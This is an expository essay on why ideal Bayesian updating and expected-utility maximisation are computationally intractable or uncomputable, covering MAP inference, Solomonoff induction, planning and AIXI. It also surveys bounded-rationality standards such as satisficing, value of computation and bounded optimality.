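Sometimes an agent doesn't need to know any probabilities. A doctor, for example, may only want to know which combination of diseases best explains the symptoms. This calculation is called finding the most probable explanation, and cognitive scientists use it to model how people see, learn language and work out each other's goals. It is NP-hard, and approximating it is generally NP-hard too, according to Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij's *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a letter to a journal editor. This holds both for finding an explanation almost as probable as the best one and for finding one whose probability is above a fixed threshold, for any threshold between 0 and 1. The letter responds to the many defenders of these models who had told critics that the mind only approximates the calculation.

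Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, considers other meanings of "approximate". It is NP-hard to find an explanation that is guaranteed to agree with the best one on even a single variable, or one that is guaranteed to be among the best $m$ for any fixed $m$.

Modellers often find these algorithms fast and accurate, which seems to contradict the results above. The letter explains that their models allow any network, but their algorithms do well only on some. Restricting the networks is what makes the problem tractable, and with suitable restrictions the exact calculation may be feasible too.

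The best-known restriction is on treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a simple tree. To find it, we first link any two parents of the same node and ignore the direction of the arrows. We then sort the nodes into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree, so that every linked pair shares some group and all the groups containing a given node are connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes this size smallest. The walker's weather model has a treewidth of 1, because the groups can be days 1 and 2, days 2 and 3, and so on.

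Exact algorithms can work through the groups one at a time, and with yes-or-no variables each extra member of a group doubles the work. For 400 variables and treewidth $w$, they take at most about $400\times2^{w+1}$ steps. That is 1,600 steps for a treewidth of 1, and about 840 million for a treewidth of 20, which a computer could do in a second. For a treewidth of 60 it is about $9\times10^{20}$, which would take 29,000 years at a billion steps a second. A much better exact algorithm is unlikely, because Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag showed in 2010 that efficient exact inference for arbitrary probabilities requires low treewidth, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time.

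A designer could therefore get exact updating by giving an agent only networks of low treewidth. This agent would conditionalise perfectly and so meet the ideal, which doesn't require a particular prior. But if the weather depends on many interacting influences that the network leaves out, the agent's posteriors would be computed exactly from a bad model. An agent that updates approximately on a better model might predict the weather more accurately, even though it is further from the ideal.

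### A prior over all programs

A designer who worries about leaving something out might go to the other extreme and include every pattern that a computer could produce. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in the 1960s. Suppose the agent observes a stream of 0s and 1s, and imagine feeding a universal computer $U$ a program written by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior probability $M(x)$ is the chance that the computer's output begins with the string $x$:

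$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum includes only programs that have no spare bits at the end. Shorter programs get more weight, so the agent favours simple patterns. After seeing $x$, its credence that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, which is ordinary conditionalisation. This method is called Solomonoff induction.

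No algorithm can compute these predictions, or even reliably come within 0.1 of them. If one could, we could use it to write a program $D$ that prints bits forever. Before each bit, $D$ would estimate the agent's credence that the bit will be 0, then print 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Solomonoff's agent would then never give the bit $D$ prints a credence above 0.6, so the prior probability of $D$'s first $n$ bits would be at most $0.6^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. But $D$ is one of the programs in the sum, so if it is $L$ bits long, the probability of its output is at least $2^{-L}$ for every $n$. These bounds contradict each other when $n$ is large, so no such algorithm exists.

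An algorithm can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel, giving each more and more time, and adding $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total whenever a program $p$ prints $x$. The total never falls, and it gets arbitrarily close to $M(x)$. But a program that has printed nothing in a trillion steps may still print $x$ later, and no algorithm can work out in general how much is left to add. Each prediction is a ratio of two such totals, both of which can still rise, so its estimate can go up or down at any stage. As with logical induction, the estimates converge to the right answer, but no algorithm can compute in general how long they will take to get close.

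The uncomputability comes from the size of the prior. An agent with a computable prior over finitely many states can always update by listing them, if it has enough time. But a smaller prior has a drawback, because the construction of $D$ works against any computable predictor. For each predictor, there is a stream of bits on which the probability it assigns to the correct next bit is never much above 1/2, although a short program with access to a copy of the predictor could print that stream. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with Solomonoff's prior, is therefore also uncomputable.

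### From posteriors to choices

An agent needs its posterior mainly to make choices, and a choice may require much less information than the full posterior contains. For example, the walker with the second set of utilities (4 for staying dry with an umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry with free hands) should take the umbrella whenever her credence in rain is above 2/3, so she makes the same choice at 0.7 as at 0.9.

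In the preprint *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) shows that choosing the best act can be hard even in a problem this small. When the walker first heard a forecast, she knew how often the station says "dry" before wet days and before dry days. In Liu's model she instead has the station's program, which takes the weather and some random bits as input and prints a forecast, and she has to work out the frequencies herself. If one act is best whatever the weather, she can ignore the forecast and choose that act. Otherwise, no polynomial-time method chooses the best act for every possible program and forecast, assuming that there is no polynomial-time way to tell whether more than half of the possible assignments satisfy a formula.

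The proof encodes such a formula in the station's program. The program could be written so that the walker's ideal credence in rain after hearing "dry" rises linearly with the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, from 1/2 if none do to 5/6 if all do. It passes 2/3 when half do, so correctly deciding whether to take her umbrella would answer the question about the formula.

Near the threshold the two acts are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one there does little harm. Liu therefore also considers a weaker requirement, that after every forecast the act's expected utility be at least some fraction of the best available. If the walker always takes the umbrella, she gets at least half, since she gets 4 when the most she could have had is 8. Guaranteeing any more than half is intractable unless P = NP. If she tosses a coin each morning, she can guarantee three quarters on average,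 but under a similar assumption she can't efficiently do better than that.

The walker can do better if she only wants to do well on average over all the forecasts she might hear. With a 0.6 chance of rain, never taking the umbrella is worth 4.4, and knowing the weather in advance would be worth 5.6, so she can get 79% of the best possible result without listening to any forecast. Under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, Liu shows that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction for every station. Liu defends the assumption in the preprint by noting that several cryptosystems depend on it. But the proof needs a station with an enormous number of possible forecasts. If the station only says "wet" or "dry", the walker can run its program many times for each kind of weather and count how often it prints each forecast. By Liu's formula, about 175,000 runs for each kind of weather are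 enough to get 99% of the best achievable average, with 95% confidence.

These results are consistent because rare events barely affect an average. If the station forecasts "dry" once in 10<sup>15</sup> forecasts, the walker's test runs will almost certainly never include it, and she won't know what to do when she hears it. This barely changes her average, but it rules out any guarantee that covers every forecast. For safety, the rare forecast may be the important one. Liu's formula partly reflects this, since the number of runs grows with the square of the largest utility at stake.

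### Which cases a real system meets

All the intractability results above are about the worst case, and Liu notes that they don't make every signal hard to interpret. Kwisthout's 2015 paper mentions that approximate methods often seem to estimate posteriors reasonably well even in networks of high treewidth, though at the time nobody knew whether there was a theoretical reason for it. Stenseke concludes in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) that "perfect moral machines are impossible", partly because causal inference is computationally hard. That is right if a perfect machine has to get every possible case right, but it leaves open how well a machine would do in practice, such as in a hospital or on a road.

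Finding out would require knowing how often hard cases come up, which depends partly on where the evidence comes from. Some people produce hard cases on purpose. A computer can multiply two secret 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, and an ideal agent that saw only the product would immediately be certain of both factors, just as it would know that 8,633 is 89 × 97. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes in a feasible time, and widely used encryption relies on this. Liu suggests that a sender could also design a signal so that a receiver with limited computing power can't extract the information that matters. So a system that does well on evidence from nature might do much worse on evidence from someone trying to mislead it.

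A system may also be unable to tell which kind of case it is in. One condition under which sampling is efficient is that the network has a small dependence value, which measures how strongly its variables depend on each other given the evidence. A moderate number of samples will then give a good estimate of the posterior. But as Kwisthout points out, calculating the dependence value normally requires the posterior probabilities that the system is trying to estimate.

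## Why expected-utility maximisation cannot be computed in general

An agent that already had all its probabilities would still have to find the act with the highest expected utility, and the number of possible acts grows as quickly as the number of states. A shopper who chooses between two suppliers for each of thirty items has more than a billion possible orders to compare.

### Choosing a bundle

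*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) studies agents that make many choices at once. An outcome is a list of numbers, such as the amounts of $n$ different goods, and the agent chooses between lotteries over such lists. Some menus offer just two lotteries, while others offer a separate choice for each item, which the agent can combine as it likes. The agent is rational if, on every menu, it picks the lottery with the highest expected value of some fixed, continuous utility function. Its choices are tractable if an algorithm can make them in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. For example, a menu with two suppliers for each of $n$ items contains $2^n$ possible orders, but the length of its description grows only in proportion to $n$.

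Camara gives the example of a shopper who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so her utility is 1 if any fruit arrives and 0 if none does. For both apples and pears, she can choose a supplier who delivers if a coin lands heads or one who delivers if it lands tails, and the same coin decides every delivery. Her expected utility is 1 if she uses the heads supplier for one fruit and the tails supplier for the other, but 1/2 if she uses the heads supplier for both. Each supplier delivers with probability 1/2, so a shopper who thinks about apples and pears separately has no reason to hedge.

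With two fruits the answer is obvious, but suppose there are $n$ fruits and $m$ equally likely kinds of weather, and that exactly two suppliers get through in each kind. In high wind, for example, they might be the first apple supplier and the second pear supplier. The best order is the one that brings at least one piece of fruit in as many kinds of weather as possible. Finding it is equivalent to MAX 2-SAT, the problem of finding how many logical clauses such as "A or not B" can be true together, which is NP-hard. It is hard even though the shopper knows every probability exactly and can quickly work out the expected utility of any one order by counting kinds of weather.

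Camara proves that when a utility function treats the items as interchangeable, no efficient method makes the best choice from every menu, unless the function is a sum of separate utilities, one for each item. The proof assumes only that P ≠ NP. The result applies to an investor who cares about her total income from many assets. Her utility is a sum of this kind only if an extra dollar is worth the same to her however many she has. If she is at all averse to risk, no efficient method makes the best choice from every menu.

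Some interaction is manageable if the items are not interchangeable. Someone deciding where to live and what to buy may want snow boots in Chicago and petrol in Los Angeles. She can work out the best purchases for each city, one product at a time, and then choose the city. Camara shows that working backwards in this way is efficient if few enough choices interact. To measure the interaction, we draw a node for each choice and link the pairs that interact. We then delete nodes and merge linked ones until every remaining node is linked to every other. The largest number of nodes that can remain must grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of choices. To show that nothing beyond this is tractable, Camara needs a stronger assumption, roughly that 3SAT takes exponential time even for a machine that gets a short hint for each size of problem.

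### The cost of keeping the axioms

If an agent can't efficiently find the best option, it might settle for one that is nearly as good. Camara shows that for many utility functions, an efficient agent can guarantee a nearly optimal choice only by violating the axioms of expected-utility theory.

Suppose the shopper's fruit now keeps a little longer, so that $k$ deliveries are worth $\sqrt{k}$ to her. There are ten fruits and twelve equally likely kinds of weather. Each fruit has a local supplier who delivers in only one kind of weather, different for each fruit. Any fruit can instead come by train, which runs in the two remaining kinds of weather. For any single fruit the train is better, since it comes with probability 2/12 instead of 1/12. A shopper whose utility function is a sum over fruits therefore orders everything by train. Measured by $\sqrt{k}$, the expected value of this order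 is 2/12 × √10, or about 0.53. The best order uses the train for one fruit and local suppliers for the other nine, and its expected value is 11/12, or about 0.92. With a thousand fruits and 1,002 kinds of weather, ordering everything by train is worth about 0.06, and the best order is worth almost 1.

Using a different utility function wouldn't solve her problem. An efficient agent that obeys the axioms must act as if it had a utility function with few interactions, so when there are many fruits, a large group of them don't interact with each other in that function. Camara uses that group to construct a menu like the one above. As the number of items grows, the share of the best possible result that such an agent can guarantee falls to zero. The proof covers utility functions that treat items as interchangeable, always increase with more of any item, and grow sufficiently slowly, as the square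 root does. It assumes that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, even with short hints.

A greedy method does much better. The shopper picks a supplier for the first fruit as if it were the only one she was ordering, then picks one for the second given her first choice, and so on. In the example, she orders the first fruit by train. A second fruit by train would add only 0.07, while one from a local supplier would add 0.08, so she orders the second and all the rest locally. This is the best order she could place. On any menu with a separate choice for each item, the greedy method gets at least half the best possible expected utility, provided more is never worse and returns diminish. If she can eat only one piece of fruit, a method that makes some choices at random guarantees at least 63% of the best possible expected utility on average.

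The greedy shopper chooses as if no improvement in the second fruit could make up for the slightest loss on the first. This violates the continuity axiom, so she isn't maximising the expected value of any continuous utility function. Camara also describes an agent that computes both the greedy choice and the choice of some efficient agent that obeys the axioms, then takes whichever has the higher expected utility under its own true utility function. On this kind of menu, it never does worse than the agent that obeys the axioms, and it sometimes does far better.

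Here the agent that keeps the axioms is the one that loses out by its own standards, contrary to what coherence arguments suggest. This doesn't refute the money-pump argument, which involves a series of trades rather than a single menu. The greedy agent is probably safe from money pumps anyway, because its preferences, though odd, are complete and transitive. Camara's combined agent is less consistent. Its apparent preferences can change with the menu, and someone might find a way to exploit that.

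The theorem applies even if difficult menus are rare, because rationality as usually defined requires the best choice every time. As Camara argues in *Tractable Choice*, an algorithm that finds the best option within a minute on 99% of menus and settles for something worse on the rest may be perfectly reasonable, but it isn't rational by this definition. The ideal rational agent is held to the same standard, since it *always* maximises expected utility. Because the theorem concerns this strict standard, it doesn't establish how much an efficient agent would lose on the menus it actually meets.

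### Planning with full information

Most agents act more than once and see some of the results before they act again. The standard model of this is a Markov decision process, which has a list of states, a list of acts, and, for each act in each state, a reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. The agent aims to maximise expected total reward, so reward takes the place of utility.

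If the agent always knows which state it is in, it can plan backwards. It first finds the best act and its value in each state when one step remains. It uses those values to find the best act in each state when two steps remain, and continues back to the start. With $S$ states, $A$ acts and $T$ steps, this takes about $S^2AT$ operations, which is polynomial. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the problem is among the hardest in P, so spreading the work over many processors probably can't speed it up much.

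However, "polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, and each added yes-or-no variable doubles that number. A world with ten such variables has 1,024 states, and planning a hundred steps with ten possible acts at each step takes about a billion operations. A computer that performs a billion operations a second would finish in about a second, but with thirty variables it would need about 36,500 years. Designers usually write down a few variables and rules for how each act changes them instead of listing every state, and the planner has to work from that description. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that for some very compact descriptions, the best policy provably cannot be computed in polynomial time, whether or not P = NP. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports that planning from state variables can require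 exponential time even when the same problem can be solved in polynomial time with its states listed.

### Planning in fog

An agent that can't see which state it is in has a harder problem, because it must choose each act using everything it has observed so far. A complete plan must therefore include an act for every possible history of observations. With two possible observations per step, there are about 10<sup>15</sup> histories after fifty steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether any plan reaches a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if there are fewer steps than states.

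If the states are listed, the walker can update her beliefs by conditionalising on each new observation in about $S^2$ operations. The obstacle is evaluating acts, because to evaluate an act now she has to know which act she would choose after each possible observation, and that choice depends on what she would do after the next observation. The structure is like that of a game in which chance makes the opponent's moves.

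The best plan may also be too long to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers only plans with short descriptions, which are the only ones a real machine could store. Calculating the expected reward of one such plan is as hard as deciding whether more than half of the assignments to a Boolean formula satisfy it. To find the best short plan, the agent has to search through many plans that are each this hard to evaluate. In theory this may be easier than finding the best plan of any length, but it is still intractable.

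With no limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes uncomputable. Suppose the fog is so thick that the walker will see nothing, and she wants a sequence of moves, of any length, that reaches a hut with probability above 1/2. A program can try longer and longer sequences and calculate the success probability of each, so it will eventually find a good sequence if one exists. If none exists, the program will search forever, and no algorithm can recognise every such case.

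Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, derived this from an earlier result about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines that jump at random between a few states as they read a string. Roughly, the string can encode the record of a program's run, and the automaton can use random checks to test whether the record is genuine. The automaton can be built so that it accepts some string with high probability exactly when the program halts. In the last section, uncomputability came from a prior over all possible programs. Here the walker has a complete and correct model with finitely many states, and only her time is infinite.

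Madani, Hanks and Condon's longer article, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), extends the result to agents that discount the future, meaning they give later rewards less weight. Discounting makes the result much less serious in practice. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. All rewards after the hundredth step are then worth at most 0.0003 out of a possible total of 10. An agent that plans a hundred steps ahead therefore comes within 0.0003 of the best plan's value, though finding such a plan may take an enormous amount of computation. The undecidable question is whether the best plan's value is above some exact threshold, and this kind of approximation can't settle that if the value is too close to the threshold.

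Without discounting, approximation is undecidable too. Chatterjee and Chmelík, in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, rely on the fact that for probabilistic automata, no algorithm can always distinguish a case where success is nearly certain from one where failure is nearly certain. This matters for safety because a disaster in a thousand steps is as bad as one tomorrow, so the requirement that an agent never enter some forbidden state is naturally undiscounted. Madani and colleagues' undecidability results cover state avoidance as well as reward.

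### AIXI

The most ambitious definition of an ideal agent combines both sources of difficulty. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an agent that learns by Solomonoff induction and plans for the highest expected reward. At each step $t$ it takes an act $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. If its life ends at step $m$, it chooses

$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\,\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

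This is the same backward planning as before. The innermost pair finds the best last act by averaging over what might follow it, the next pair out uses that result to find the best act one step earlier, and so on back to the present. The difference is that AIXI doesn't know how its world works. The term $\xi$ is its probability for a series of percepts given a series of acts:

$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

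The sum includes every possible environment $\nu$ whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Environments with shorter programs get larger weights $w_\nu$, as in Solomonoff induction. The formula conditionalises automatically, because environments that gave low probability to past percepts contribute little to the sum.

AIXI is uncomputable because its prior is uncomputable. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an agent with an infinite lifetime, also fails the weaker test of being computable in the limit. They argue that any ideal for a perfect agent should pass this test, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

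One reason is that two acts can be exactly equally good. It doesn't matter which of them AIXI takes, but a program that only has estimates of their values may switch between them forever. The other reason is that some environments' programs stop producing percepts. Hutter's original formula counts rewards only in futures that go on forever, so applying it requires knowing which programs never stop producing percepts.

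Leike and Hutter fix both problems by counting rewards as they arrive and accepting any act whose value is within some small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. Near-optimal acts are then computable in the limit, but for at least some universal computers they are still not computable outright, so an agent that has to act by a deadline can't know whether its current answer is near-optimal. If the environment is computable and the agent knows what it is, near-optimal acts are computable, though computing them may take an extremely long time.

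Hutter also defined a version that always finishes, called AIXItl. It considers every program at most $l$ bits long that runs for at most $t$ steps per turn. Each program has to output an act and an estimate of the reward it will get. AIXItl keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that they never overestimate. On every turn it runs all of these and takes the act with the highest estimate. Its provable reward is therefore at least as high as that of any program within the limits. But there are about $2^l$ programs to run, so each turn takes around $t\cdot2^l$ steps, in addition to the initial search for proofs. If $l$ is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and $t$ is a thousand steps, one act would take about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> years at a billion steps a second.

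### Whether there is one ideal to approximate

The weights in AIXI's prior depend on the choice of universal computer, because a program that is short on one may be long on another. For pure prediction this choice matters less over time, because the predictions don't affect what evidence arrives, and the evidence eventually outweighs any bias in the prior. But AIXI's actions affect what evidence it receives, so a bad prior can stop it from ever getting the evidence that would correct it.

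*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes "dogmatic" priors that have this effect. Suppose AIXI can stay in a room for a reward of 0.1 per step. It gives 95% credence to a world where leaving brings a reward of 0 forever, and 5% to one where leaving brings 1 per step. Leaving has an expected reward of 0.05 per step, so AIXI stays. Both worlds look the same from inside the room, so its credences never change and it never leaves. A designer can build this kind of bias into a universal prior by choosing a suitable universal computer, and can use it to lock AIXI into almost any computable behaviour that earns some reward. Another prior makes AIXI indifferent between all its early acts. A third uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to block the proofs AIXItl needs, so it never acts.

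Pareto optimality can be defined without a prior, but it does not show that some of these agents are better than others. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments. For any policy, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes any departure from it. An agent that always stays in the room and one that never stays are therefore both Pareto optimal.

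A designer approximating the ideal agent therefore has to choose a prior first. Two agents with different priors could both follow AIXI's rule perfectly, with the same evidence and the same rewards available, and one would stay in the room forever while the other left at once. Each would have zero approximation error by its own standard but the largest possible error by the other's. The definition of the ideal does not rule out the prior of the agent that stays, though most people would call that prior unreasonable and may be right.

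*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also considers a less demanding standard, under which an agent only has to do nearly as well as possible from the position it has reached, on average over the long run. The paper constructs an agent that meets this standard and is computable in the limit. It is based on BayesExp, an agent that mostly maximises expected reward but sets aside periods for exploring. Such an agent would eventually leave the room. If leaving did bring a reward of 0 forever, the agent would still count as optimal by this standard, because nothing it could do from then on would earn more.

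## Models of rationality for agents with limited computation

The greedy shopper chose well by a method that no ideal agent would use, so distance from the ideal is a poor measure of how well an agent uses the computation it has. Since the 1950s, economists, computer scientists and psychologists have proposed other standards. Five of them are easy to confuse because they all replace "the best choice" with, roughly, "the best choice an agent can make with limited computation". The example of a simple sorting machine shows how they differ.

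The machine has to send each parcel left or right. For every parcel, the evidence makes one direction correct with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but finding the likelier direction takes a long calculation. An ideal agent would know it at once and be right 70% of the time. The machine can only draw samples from its posterior, and each sample is the likelier direction with probability 0.7. If it acts on one sample, it is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it follows the majority of three samples, it picks the likelier direction 78% of the time and is right 61% of the time.

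Suppose moving a parcel takes as long as drawing ten samples. With one sample per parcel, the machine sorts 0.58 / 11 = 0.053 parcels correctly per unit of time, but with three it sorts only 0.61 / 13 = 0.047. The example follows Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum's *One and Done?* (2014), which showed that an agent with many decisions to make often does best by acting on very few samples, or even one. How few depends on the circumstances:

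| Samples per parcel | Correct | Correct per unit of time, if a move takes 10 samples | Correct per unit of time, if a move takes 100 samples | Correct minus wrong per unit of time, if a move takes 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 0.050 | 0.00500 | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.053 | 0.00574 | 0.0145 |
| 3 | 61% | 0.047 | 0.00596 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.042 | 0.00605 | 0.0180 |
| 7 | 65% | 0.038 | 0.00607 | 0.0176 |

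Seven samples are best when moves are slow, and five are best when each mistake cancels out a success. When moves are fast and mistakes are harmless, the exact calculation would beat a single sample only if it took less time than drawing about 3.3 samples.

Sampling isn't always this easy. In *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij studied how to find the explanation that is best under most settings of a network's unobserved variables. A majority vote over random settings may need exponentially many samples to find it reliably. The vote is feasible if the network has low treewidth, each variable has few possible values, and two random settings rarely favour different explanations.

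### Satisficing

Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people often satisfice, meaning that they set an aspiration level, look at options one at a time, and take the first that meets it. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes a traveller who wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of her conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. She books the first room that qualifies, and it makes no difference to her whether it costs $149 or $1. She turns down an excellent $100 room six miles away, although if she had compared the two, she would probably have preferred it.

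How well this works depends on the aspiration level. Suppose rooms are equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and looking at another room takes effort worth 2 points. If the traveller has found a room that scores 80, one room in five would be better, by 10 points on average. Looking at one more would therefore gain her 2 points on average, which only equals the effort of looking, so she should take the first room that scores 80 or more. Whoever sets this level must know how the scores are distributed and solve a small maximisation problem. A badly chosen level can waste effort. If the sorting machine's target were 60% accuracy, it would draw three samples per parcel and sort fewer parcels correctly per hour than with one.

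Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that researchers could calculate the best aspiration levels for certain problems, but only if the rest of the agent's design was fixed. Simon's work described the way many people and organisations make decisions, but it did not give a general method for designing an agent.

Some philosophers go further and treat "good enough" as the standard of rational action. Michael Slote imagined a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price, though she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad objects that she has no reason to refuse the extra money, since she could at least give it to charity. Satisficing makes sense as a way to save effort, but she saves no effort by accepting less.

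### The value of further computation

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished perfect rationality from what he called "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after taking the cost of deliberation into account. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a method for controlling a program's reasoning in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). In simplified form, the value of carrying out a calculation $c$ is

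$$\text{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_A EU_c(A)\Big]-\max_A EU(A)-\text{cost}(c)$$

Here $EU(A)$ is the agent's current estimate of the value of act $A$, and $EU_c(A)$ is its estimate after the calculation. The agent should keep calculating while this value is positive.

The walker whose friend would help her only if 8,633 is prime can use this rule. If her credence that it is prime is 0.5, leaving her umbrella has an expected value of 7 and taking it has a value of 5. If she does the division and the number is prime, she will leave the umbrella and get 10. If it isn't, leaving would get her only 4, so she will take the umbrella and get 5. The average is 7.5, which is 0.5 more than she can expect without the division, so she should do it if the effort lowers her payoff by less than that. If taking the umbrella were worth only 3, she would leave it whatever the answer was, so the division would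 gain her nothing.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) applied the same idea to an intensive-care unit. A computer has to decide whether to give a patient a costly treatment, and more computation makes its estimate of the patient's condition more precise. Horvitz separated the value of better information about the patient from the value lost by waiting for it. Suppose a slow simulation gives an answer worth 90 after ten minutes, and a rough method gives one worth 60 after one minute. If an answer loses 1% of its value each minute, the simulation's answer is worth about 81 and the rough method's 59. If the patient starts to deteriorate and an answer loses 20% each minute, the simulation's is worth 10 and the rough method's 48. In an even more urgent case, a stored default rule that needs almost no computation may be best.

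The sorting machine can apply the rule too. When moves take as long as ten samples, each unit of time is worth 0.053 correct parcels. The first sample raises the machine's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.58, a gain of 0.08, which is more than its time is worth. Two further samples would add only 0.034 and take time worth 0.105, so the machine should stop after one.

But a program that considers only one calculation at a time can stop too soon. A second sample never improves the sorting machine's accuracy, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. Since it also takes time, its value is negative. A machine that looked only one sample ahead would therefore always stop after one, even when moves take as long as a hundred samples and it should draw seven. To avoid this, it would have to evaluate whole sequences of calculations, which is often harder than the original problem. Russell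 and Subramanian make this point about chess programs, where finding the most useful positions to examine before the clock runs out can take far more computation than examining them.

The rule also relies on estimates that no ideal agent would make, such as the walker's credence of 0.5 that 8,633 is prime. Good called such estimates dynamic probabilities. They break the probability axioms, but *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that many later theories still use ordinary probabilities to describe an agent's uncertainty about unfinished calculations.

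### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian avoid both difficulties by evaluating whole programs instead of single acts or calculations. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

$M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments, each with a probability. $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in those environments. The corresponding formula for a perfectly rational agent takes the maximum over every possible rule for turning observations into acts, including rules that no program on $M$ could follow in time.

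The formula needs no separate term for the time spent thinking. A chess program that finds the perfect move after its time has run out loses the game, and $V$ already includes that loss. The standard is always attainable, because at least one of the programs that a given machine can run must be the best. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs, and one or more of them will have the highest expected score in tournament chess.

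The best program can be a sequence of procedures, which a standard for single decisions would miss. Suppose a mail-sorting machine must read each postcode before the next letter arrives, and that letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A quick procedure takes one second and is right 40% of the time, while a slow one takes six seconds and is right 80% of the time. The machine sorts 36% of letters correctly using only the quick procedure and 32% using only the slow one. If it runs the quick one first, then the slow one, and uses the best result it has when the next letter arrives, it sorts 48% correctly. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter that could choose among 40 neural networks of different speeds. At the most productive arrival rate, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

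### Resource-rational analysis

For some tasks, Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program has a very simple form. If every second of thought costs a fixed amount $c$, the machine should use the single procedure with the highest value of $q-ct$, where $q$ is the expected quality of its answer and $t$ is its running time. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) made a similar trade-off the basis of a research method in psychology, in *Resource-rational analysis*. In simplified notation, the resource-rational way of reasoning is

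$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h\in H_B}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})\mid h,E]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)\mid B,E]\Big)$$

$H_B$ contains every way of reasoning that a brain $B$ can carry out, and $E$ is the environment. If each sample lowers the sorting machine's payoff by 0.053, the net value is 0.53 for acting on one sample and 0.46 for acting on three. A bounded-optimal machine would also act on one sample, but its designer would not have to decide how much time is worth, because delay already reduces the number of parcels it sorts in its lifetime.

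Lieder and Griffiths use the formula mainly to explain what people do. A psychologist describes the problem that some part of the mind solves, guesses which calculations the brain can do and what resources each one uses, and works out the best way to use them. The psychologist then compares the result with people's behaviour and revises the guesses if they don't match. This method has produced plausible explanations for mistakes that look foolish by the standard of ideal rationality. For example, people who estimate a quantity by starting from an irrelevant number and adjusting it may stop early because each adjustment takes time.

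However, the assumed penalties for using computation need independent evidence. Without it, a psychologist could explain almost any mistake as resource-rational by choosing suitable penalties, just as almost any behaviour maximises some utility function.

### Information-theoretic bounded rationality

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, in a 2013 paper that borrows its mathematics from thermodynamics, put the price on information instead of time. Their agent starts with default probabilities $p_0(x)$ for its acts, which represent what it would do without thinking. It chooses new probabilities $p(x)$ to maximise

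$$\sum_x p(x)U(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its defaults, in units of information. The solution is

$$p(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'}p_0(x')\,e^{\beta U(x')}}$$

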